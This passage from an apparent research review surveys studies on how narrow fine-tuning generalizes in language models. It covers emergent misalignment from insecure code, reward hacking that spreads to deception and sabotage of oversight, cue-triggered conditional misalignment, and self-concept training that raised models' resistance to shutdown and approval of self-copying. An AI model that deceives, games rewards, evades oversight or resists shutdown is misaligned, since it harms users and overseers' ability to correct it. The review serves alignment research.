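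The models' political answers changed, but not as predicted. The two copies answered most questions similarly, and neither leaned clearly left or right. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original model almost always gave 9. Both supported gun rights more than the original did, but they also supported abortion more. When Terry asked for explanations, the models often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense.

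Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually responded that it had none, or that the training may have made them less coherent. The study involved no deception, but it shows that a change outside the training topic need not come from the association a researcher had in mind. Broad effects alone therefore don't prove that a model has inferred a general trait.

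Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, measured how well people can foresee such effects. They used automated search to find thousands of small datasets that looked like ordinary training data but caused one of eight unrelated behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of 64 datasets correctly predicted a behavior in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier model. The search kept datasets partly because their effects were hard to predict, so the effects of ordinary data are probably easier to foresee. Still, a developer who reads a set of convenient denials and expects only a narrow effect may be wrong.

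### Larger models and longer training

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, with a second copy of each trained on secure code as a control. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence beginnings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. For the five models with an effect in at least one of two training runs, the table shows how much lower the insecure-code copy scored than the control in each run. The last column gives the share of the coding task that a model had learned by the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable.

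| Model | Parameters | Run 1 | Run 2 | Task learned before misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 | 93% and 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 97% and 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 100% |

The remaining models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, showed no effect. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 with GPT-4o included, and 0.90 in a repeat of the comparison with medical data.

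This is the best evidence that larger models generalize more widely from narrow bad data, but the models compared come from different families, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base has as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3.1 but showed a smaller effect in both runs, so post-training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones were somewhat less misaligned, though the trend wasn't statistically significant.

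The type of data may explain part of the disagreement. A small model may not recognize a subtle security flaw as a flaw, so it would learn a coding habit without learning anything about the coder. Openly harmful medical advice is easier to recognize, which would explain why small models become misaligned after training on bad advice but rarely after training on insecure code. This also matches the illustration's prediction for training data without contrasting examples, because a model must understand the lie to generalize from it.

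The last column of the table suggests that misalignment appears late in training. On average, models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which they were not more misaligned than their controls by a statistically significant margin. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore describe emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. But this test could have missed small effects at earlier checkpoints. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found a more gradual relationship in Qwen2.5-32B trained on risky financial advice, where misalignment usually grew as the error on the training data fell.

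*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two results. Across five models, it compared how often a trained persona appeared inside the training domain (*p*) and outside it (*q*). The two rates fell along roughly the same line after a probit transformation, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve:

Φ⁻¹(*q*) = *a* + *b* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is −2 and *b* is 1. A model that shows the persona 50% of the time inside the domain shows it about 2% of the time outside. At 97.7% inside, the rate outside is 50%, and at 99.9% it is 86%. Developers who monitored only the domain would see little change during the last part of training, while the rate outside rose sharply. The misalignment would seem to appear suddenly at the end, even though the relationship between the two rates had stayed the same throughout.

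If the relationship holds for deception, a model that denies having a system prompt 999 times in 1,000 would be more likely to lie elsewhere than one that denies it 9 times in 10. But the strength of the relationship can depend on which layers are trained. In three of the models, training only the early layers could make the persona spread more than training the whole network did.

### Honesty outside the training topic

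Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested honesty directly, whereas most tests of emergent misalignment look for malice, such as a wish to rule the world. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice, and compared each model with one trained on normal answers in the same field. In one test, they first asked the model plainly what it believed, then gave it a reason to say something else. For example, the model might know that a product contains harmful substances but have to answer a customer who asks if the product is safe.

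On questions about facts, the honesty score was 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after training on normal mathematics. It was 38.0 after training on wrong medical advice and 55.1 after normal medical advice. On requests for disinformation, training on insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it. So narrow training can make even a model with 8 billion parameters less honest in other areas, though not on every test.

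A second benchmark, which compares a model's written reasoning with its final answer, gave less clear results. The overall deception rate was 34.5% after training on severely wrong medical advice and 22.2% after training on normal advice. After training on the most severe insecure code, it was 26.8%, almost the same as the original model's 26.9%. Llama's deception rate didn't rise steadily with the share of bad medical advice mixed into ordinary training data. It was 25.7% with no bad advice, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%.

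The models in this study learned from wrong answers, not from lies told for a reason. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) also used training that had no benign purpose. It trained models on antisocial traits and then gave them a deception task. The average number of deceptive lies rose from 1.03 to 1.44, while honesty that benefits others fell only from 2.41 to 2.31.

Reward hacking is closer to deception with a purpose, because the model exploits flaws in how its work is scored to get a high score, against its developers' wishes. When a model hacked rewards on real coding tasks, the OpenAI researchers found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Dishonesty can therefore spread without the stereotypical villainy that many evaluations look for.

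In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack rewards in a production training setting also became more broadly misaligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues' description of the study, later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests, where a model carries out tasks with some independence.

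Ordinary commercial training can have a similar effect. Ye and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that training Claude Opus 4.7 on a business skills dataset increased its dishonesty after deployment. Anthropic used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8. The case is worrying for developers because the data presumably had a legitimate purpose and looked unrelated to honesty. But a skills dataset is different from examples of deliberate lying, and the case doesn't show what the model learned that made it more dishonest.

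Models can also deceive selectively without such training. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gave customer service agents a business incentive but no instruction to deceive. Their deception rates varied widely across eight service domains, and the domain where they lied most differed by model. Researchers who train a model to lie therefore need to compare it with the original model in every domain they test, because a high rate in one domain may predate the training.

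### Supplying a reason during training

Betley and colleagues' original study had a second control that used the same insecure code as the main experiment, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what vulnerable code looks like. The resulting models showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions. The researchers attributed this to the assistant's behavior no longer implying bad intentions. But the control also removed the deception, because the users had asked for flawed code.

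Inoculation prompting turns this control into a technique. Before fine-tuning, the developer adds a system prompt that asks for or describes the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish". When tested without the prompt, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

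Using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unusual tastes, though the models still learned the narrow behavior. Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the behavior less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose a malicious assistant would write flawed code 90 times in 100 and an ordinary one once in 100. Each flawed example multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 90. If the system prompt asks for flaws, an ordinary but obedient assistant might also write them 90 times in 100, and the example leaves the odds unchanged.

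Two further experiments support this account. A prompt that resembled an effective one but didn't mention flawed code had no protective effect, so the meaning of the prompt matters. A separate paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found in a toy setting that how strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training predicts how much it suppresses that trait afterwards.

As a precaution, developers could apply this method to the trained denial by including the operator's request for secrecy in every training example. The denial would then be evidence of obedience more than of dishonesty. But the model might learn to lie whenever an operator asks, which is still broader than the developers intended.

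### Misbehavior behind a cue

A model that passes the standard tests may still be misaligned in contexts that resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave some when the same questions included a reference to the sea. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

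In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. With a system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

The educational control had the same problem in one of two models. When the researchers added an educational framing to unrelated questions, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without the framing. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code was more effective, leaving GPT-4o with a misalignment rate of about 0.4% even when the coding cue was present.

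Training on poisonous recipes for fish dishes made the model misaligned on many subjects when the prompt contained something related to the sea. These results support neither reading of the trained lie, because a narrow condition triggered broad misalignment. Similarly, a model trained to protect an operator's secret might deceive people about many things whenever a conversation mentions confidentiality, even if there is no secret to protect.

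The cues can be superficial. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that makes a model take on the persona of Adolf Hitler when a prompt has a certain format. During training, they used the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, but with the inoculation prompt they nearly always did. Some also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The models had apparently linked the persona to the prompt's words more than to its meaning.

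*ContextLift* (2026) shows that better training data can narrow the behavior itself. Its models learned to give bad advice about security, law or medicine. Mixing in generic good examples reduced misaligned answers to between 1.9% and 5.6% on questions without a cue. A single sentence that evoked the training domain raised the rate again, and the method then replaced half of the generic examples with versions set in contexts that resembled the bad data:

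| Training domain | Misaligned answers with a cue, generic good examples | With good examples in matching contexts | Bad advice inside the domain, matching contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 18.9% | 2.6% | 92.9% |
| Law | 41.9% | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Medicine | 58.2% | 12.8% | 98.6% |

The improvement came from examples of good behavior in cases where the broader reading predicted bad behavior, as in the calculation with three honest examples. Repeating the generic examples didn't help. The last column shows that the models still gave bad advice nearly every time within the domain, so a strongly trained behavior can stay fairly narrow if the data contain the right contrasting examples. The rival forecast requires larger models to make better use of those examples, and the results don't show whether they do.

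### Deception with a benign purpose

None of these studies trained a model to deceive people for a benign purpose and then tested its honesty where that purpose didn't apply. The four-step argument is about this case, so the evidence for it is indirect.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) addresses a similar case, in which developers train models to say they have no preferences. It argues that if this teaches models to misrepresent their own states, the dishonesty should generalize as it does in emergent misalignment. This prediction rests on analogy rather than experiment, and it assumes that the trained statements are false. It also doesn't account for the educational control, which showed that the same outputs had much less effect when the context gave an innocent reason for them.

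The closest experiment, by Dubiński and colleagues, trained a model to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions. During training, a system prompt instructed the model to give these answers on purpose, "as if playing a game", and to answer everything else accurately and helpfully. The prompt thus gave the lies a harmless purpose and explicitly limited them to trivia. The users' questions contained no sign of a game, and the researchers removed any answer that hinted at being intentionally wrong.

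Even so, when DeepSeek-V3.1 was given the same system prompt, 18.4% of its answers to the standard misalignment questions were misaligned, although none of these were trivia questions. The rate fell to 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning, in which the model that produced the answers could explain why it was giving a wrong one. Part of the reduction may come from the format, since the rate was 6.3% when the researchers kept the reasoning markers but removed the reasoning.

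A benign purpose therefore doesn't guarantee a narrow effect, even when the prompt states that purpose. But the test counted misaligned answers of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how often the model lied about other subjects. Obviously wrong trivia answers also differ from plausible denials that protect someone's interests. And because the prompt stated the purpose, the model didn't have to infer it from the lies.

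A direct test would train models on two datasets containing identical denials. In one dataset, the surrounding conversation would show that the denial protects an operator's legitimate secret, and in the other that it cheats the user. Half of the models in each group would also train on honest answers in situations where a different lie would have helped. Researchers could then ask the models about unrelated matters such as refunds and safety tests, with and without references to confidentiality, and repeat the experiment at several sizes within one model family. The models trained on both the legitimate secret and the honest answers would be the hardest test for the four-step argument, because the rival forecast is that larger models will lie least in that group.

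## Whether a self-description changes what the model does

A model trained to deny having a system prompt might come to say "I mislead people" and also mislead customers about refunds. Feedback, the fourth step of the argument, is the claim that the first of these helps cause the second. Let *W* be the change that training makes to the weights, *D* the model's description of itself, and *C* its conduct on subjects outside its training. Two causal pictures are possible:

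- Guidance: *W* → *D* → *C*
- Common cause: *D* ← *W* → *C*

In the second picture, the self-description follows the model's behavior, but editing the description doesn't change what the model does.

Both pictures predict that models which lie more will also call themselves liars more often. The correlation that Vaugrante and colleagues found between conduct and self-ratings therefore fits either one. An experimenter who sets the description independently can decide between them. Writing do(*D*) for that step, guidance predicts

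P(lie | do("I mislead people")) > P(lie | do("I am honest"))

while a common cause predicts that the two sides are equal. In practice, this means fine-tuning a model only on statements about itself, with no examples of the conduct, and then testing it in areas the statements don't mention.

This intervention doesn't fully isolate the effect of the self-description, because training on statements also changes the weights. On the single-vector account, training a model to say "I mislead people" might move its activations toward the concept of a liar. The model would then lie more even if the sentence itself had no influence. That would still count as feedback, since the argument requires only a self-representation that affects behavior.

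A change in behavior wouldn't show that the self-description had an effect if the training had just made the model more hostile or erratic. Behavior can also shift for unrelated reasons, as it did when *Strangers to Themselves* trained models on accurate records of their own behavior. A useful experiment therefore has to show that the model's behavior changes in the direction the description implies, and that its other behavior doesn't change.

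### Training a model only on what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, came close to this design. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements about what the model's "I" refers to. In one version, "I" refers to the model's weights, and the model ends when no copy of them exists. In the others, it refers to the running process, the whole family of related models, the model's objective, or its preferences. Each version had 1,200 questions and answers. A separate model checked that none of them stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgment, or made a claim about consciousness.

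The researchers presented scenarios in which a maintainer proposes to end one of these five things and leave the others alone, without reducing performance. The first column of numbers below shows how much more often each version rejected the proposal to end its own "I" than the original models did. In two further tests, the maintainer proposes to shut down the current system and hand its work to another one, or to make an extra copy of a system, which would bring no practical benefit. All figures are averages over the five models.

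| What "I" refers to | Change in rejecting its own end (points) | Approves replacement by an identical system | Approves replacement by an unrelated system | Approves copying itself | Approves copying an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | – | 47% | 58% | 15% | 0% |
| Weights | +45 | 74% | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Running process | +52 | 11% | 5% | 24% | 13% |
| Model family | +27 | 74% | 28% | 42% | 19% |
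| Objective | +8 | 95% | 52% | 43% | 16% |
| Preferences | +24 | 84% | 13% | 45% | 25% |

The models rejected operations that would end something other than their own "I" less often in 14 of 20 cases, so they didn't simply become more protective of themselves. For example, a model trained to identify with its family rejected each of the other four operations 17 to 35 points less often.

Some of the results could simply reflect that a model trained on 1,200 answers about weights will favor any option that mentions weights. When asked to rank what a new deployment should keep, the models trained on these answers put the weights first 74 percentage points more often than the original models did. In another scenario, the models could increase the share of one self-conception in their successor's training data, and they chose their own in 67% to 88% of responses. Even the models that identified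 with a running process did this, although no successor could be that process.

The replacement test is much harder to explain this way. Both versions delete the current system's weights. Models that identified with their weights accepted deletion 74% of the time when an identical system would continue, but only 18% when the replacement was unrelated. They seem to have inferred whether what they called "I" would survive. Models that identified with the running process, which ends in both versions, refused both.

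Most of the increase in approval of self-copying is a general tolerance for copying, which the self-description doesn't predict. In the models trained on weights, approval of self-copying rose by 38 points, from 15% to 53%, but approval of copying an unrelated system rose by 29 points, so only about 9 points of the increase are specific to the self. The same subtraction gives 8 points for family, 12 for objective and 5 for preferences.

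This is still the best evidence here that a description can affect choices the training never demonstrated. But every choice was an answer to a hypothetical question, and the scenarios were about shutdown, copying and succession, which are close to the subject of the training, so the results don't show that a model which calls itself a liar will lie to a customer. Hao and Ho also trained each version with only one random seed.

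*The Consciousness Cluster* by Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) used a self-description with more content. According to Hao and Ho's summary, training models to claim to be conscious was enough to change their preferences about being shut down, having their weights deleted, keeping memories, being monitored and acting autonomously. These preferences appeared together in a variety of models.

Human writing connects consciousness with nearly everything on that list, since conscious characters in fiction usually want to go on living and dislike being watched. The result fits the idea that a statement about oneself brings its usual associations with it. A statement such as "I mislead people" also has strong associations, which point toward more deception. Whether such associations affect conduct as well as stated preferences is a separate question.

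### What training documents say about AI systems

A developer can also change what a model expects of AI systems in general. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They removed most such text from one model's data. For two others, they added synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and makes the harmful choice (for one model) or the responsible choice (for the other). These additions made up about 1% of the training text.

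The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, and none were written for the second.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
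|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about responsible AI had a large effect that carried over fully to the second set of questions, while the documents about harmful AI had a small effect that didn't carry over. Differences also remained after post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about responsible AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, so training on descriptions of badly behaved AI doesn't reliably make a model behave badly.

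These documents, about 2,800 for each question in the first set, narrated what an AI did in a similar situation and why, so they weren't pure descriptions. A model could learn from them how an AI assistant responds to such dilemmas without forming any view about its own character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which introduced a persona from the start of pretraining, also found better adherence to a written constitution and a different ranking of values. It measured constitution-following with multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how such models act during a longer task.

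Two results about emergent misalignment suggest which kind of document matters for the trained lie. Tice and colleagues found that training a model on stories of responsible AI did not protect it from emergent misalignment. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues used more targeted documents with their reward-hacking models, which broke the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behavior, and the emergent misalignment disappeared.

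The second result is relevant to why the effects of narrow training spread, because the documents changed what the narrow behavior implied about whoever did it. If that implication drives the spread, documents explaining that a discreet assistant may conceal a system prompt might prevent a trained denial from spreading, while documents praising AI honesty in general might not. The two studies used very different models and training, so the comparison is loose.

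### Documents that deny a trait

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can fail to learn negations in their training text. This is a reason for caution about the obvious document for a developer to write, one stating "this model does not mislead people". *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper as an example of models learning facts imperfectly from synthetic documents. According to a later LessWrong post, *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, a model trained on text with a disclaimer may behave as if the disclaimer had been missing. *Negation Neglect* also includes an experiment with misaligned conversations that closely resembles inoculation prompting.

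A thousand documents saying that a model doesn't deceive people would also repeatedly pair the model's name with deception. If the model learns that association but not the negation, training on the documents could make it more likely to deceive people.

However, mentioning bad conduct isn't always harmful. Many of Tice and colleagues' most effective documents described an AI that considered the misaligned action and then chose the aligned one. They stated what the AI did, so a model could learn the right conduct without processing a negation. This may be why they worked, although the researchers didn't test that explanation.

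### When the description and the conduct come apart

If a self-description guides a model's behavior, a model that loses the description should tend to stop behaving that way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* tracked both during training. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers describing each of three fictitious chatbots. One of them, Axolotl, replies in words that begin with vowels. Over seven further rounds, they trained the model on replies with a rising share of such words, from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. These replies never mentioned Axolotl. A control model went through the same seven rounds without first being trained on the descriptions.

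The descriptions made the habit easier to learn. After four rounds, half the words in the model's replies began with vowels, a level the control model reached only after seven. This resembles the earlier result in which a description of Pangolin helped a model find a hidden reward for German.

The model called itself Axolotl more and more often until the second round, then mostly less often. From the sixth round on, it used the name less than it had before the first. The vowel habit, however, rose sharply in the fourth round and stayed above the control model's. Identifying as Axolotl may have helped start the habit, but the habit clearly didn't depend on it later. The researchers suggest that the model may have forgotten the name as training went on.

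The control was also weaker than it could have been, because it was not trained on any descriptions. Training it on descriptions of other chatbots would have shown whether the content of the descriptions mattered. GPT-4o mini learned the habit no faster with the descriptions than without them. The researchers conjecture that it was too small, but the two commercial models may differ in other ways.

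A related test put the example replies in the prompt. After reading German replies attributed to itself, GPT-4o gave its name as Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% with no examples. It failed to make the same kind of inference for the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. Its ability to infer its identity from its behavior was therefore also inconsistent.

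Baines and colleagues found a sharper separation in models with up to 110 billion parameters. They used midtraining, which continues training a base model on documents before it becomes a chat model. The documents described AI clerks that assign trading crews to voyages in an invented world. In one version, the clerks follow a charter that ignores price, and in the other they look for the cheapest crew. After midtraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice, then tested them on cases where the motives conflicted.

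Models that had read documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those that had read about profit took the cheapest crew 92% of the time, as guidance predicts. The assignments were ambiguous, and the description a model had already read determined how it interpreted them. The denials are similarly ambiguous, since they could come from a general liar or a discreet Assistant.

Then the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with cases that favored the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, even though the model had been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. In conversation, it could still recall the charter's clauses, and it expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as the model that still followed the charter.

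A few examples of conduct had therefore changed what the model did but not its stated motive. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, some models quoted phrases from the charter in their written reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

The charter also had only a limited effect on behavior that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the assignments illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses, the largest model obeyed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model that had read unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. Some of the apparent effect of a description may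 therefore come from examples in the documents.

Midtraining did not change the behavior of a model with 4 billion parameters at any amount the researchers tried, but it did change the behavior of models with 12 billion or more. The larger models were still just as easily overridden by a little conflicting data. Most of these results come from a single training run each, and the documents were about AI clerks in general rather than the model being trained.

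Ordinary chat models show a similar gap between self-description and behavior. *Position* (2026), which proposes training language models for self-consistency, cites studies in which models claimed good traits on questionnaires but didn't reliably show them in their later behavior. It suggests rewarding models when a declared trait matches what they do, and there would be little need for this if self-descriptions already governed their conduct.

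### A belief or a part to play

Even when a description changes a model's behavior, the model may have adopted the described character without believing anything about itself. Similarly, an actor who learns that his character is a thief will steal on stage without believing that he is a thief himself.

Models can take on a character from a description. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) gave models a policy of about 150 words that assigned them certain preferences and had them describe themselves while following it. They put these descriptions in the prompts of other models and compared the choices on a scale where 1 means identical. The descriptions moved the other models toward the assigned preferences by 0.185, nearly as far as the policy itself did (0.198). The receiving models had no reason to treat the text as true of them.

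Descriptions that models wrote about their ordinary preferences had no such effect. Across ten models, they brought the models that read them no closer to the writer's choices on average. A fresh copy of the writer normally matched the original at 0.979, but at only 0.918 after reading the original's self-description. Unrelated prose of similar length caused a shift almost as large. A self-description can therefore change a model's behavior without moving it toward what the description says, which is one more reason to check the direction of any change.

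These descriptions were in the prompt, and one learned in training might work differently. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) looked inside a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for signs that its prompted claims of experience were role-play. Suppressing internal features related to deception and role-play made the claims much more frequent, and amplifying those features made them rarer. If the claims were role-play, one would expect the opposite. But the same features might also support the denials of experience that developers train into assistants, in which case suppressing the features would only remove the denials. The experiment also measured only the model's claims, so it doesn't show whether a self-description changes what the model does.

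For most users, it would make no difference whether the network's representation of the Assistant counts as a belief. In Marks and colleagues' account, the Assistant is a character, and a customer who asks about a refund always talks to that character. If the network represents the Assistant as a liar, the Assistant lies to the customer.

A trait that belongs to the Assistant should weaken when a system prompt assigns the model another name and personality, or when the model writes code with no speaker. If the network instead represents the trait as a fact about all its outputs, the trait should persist in those cases. Contrary evidence, such as a long record of its own honest answers, should make a model less sure if it believes it misleads people, but gives a model playing a liar no reason to stop playing one.

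A model that believes a description of itself would also respond to a fault differently from a model playing a character. Someone who believes he is forgetful writes things down. Similarly, a model that believed it tended to mislead customers, and still aimed to be honest, might check the refund policy twice or warn the customer to verify the answer, while a model playing a liar would lie. The belief "I mislead people" could therefore make a model more honest. For the feedback the argument needs, the model must have an accurate self-description and also treat it as a guide to how it should act.

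Hao and Ho's results on this point are somewhat more consistent with the models believing the self-description. The models that identified with their weights accepted or refused deletion depending on whether the weights survived elsewhere, as expected if they combined a new fact about themselves with an existing reluctance to end. With the trained lie, the existing tendency would usually be the honesty that developers train into assistants, which would conflict with the new description.
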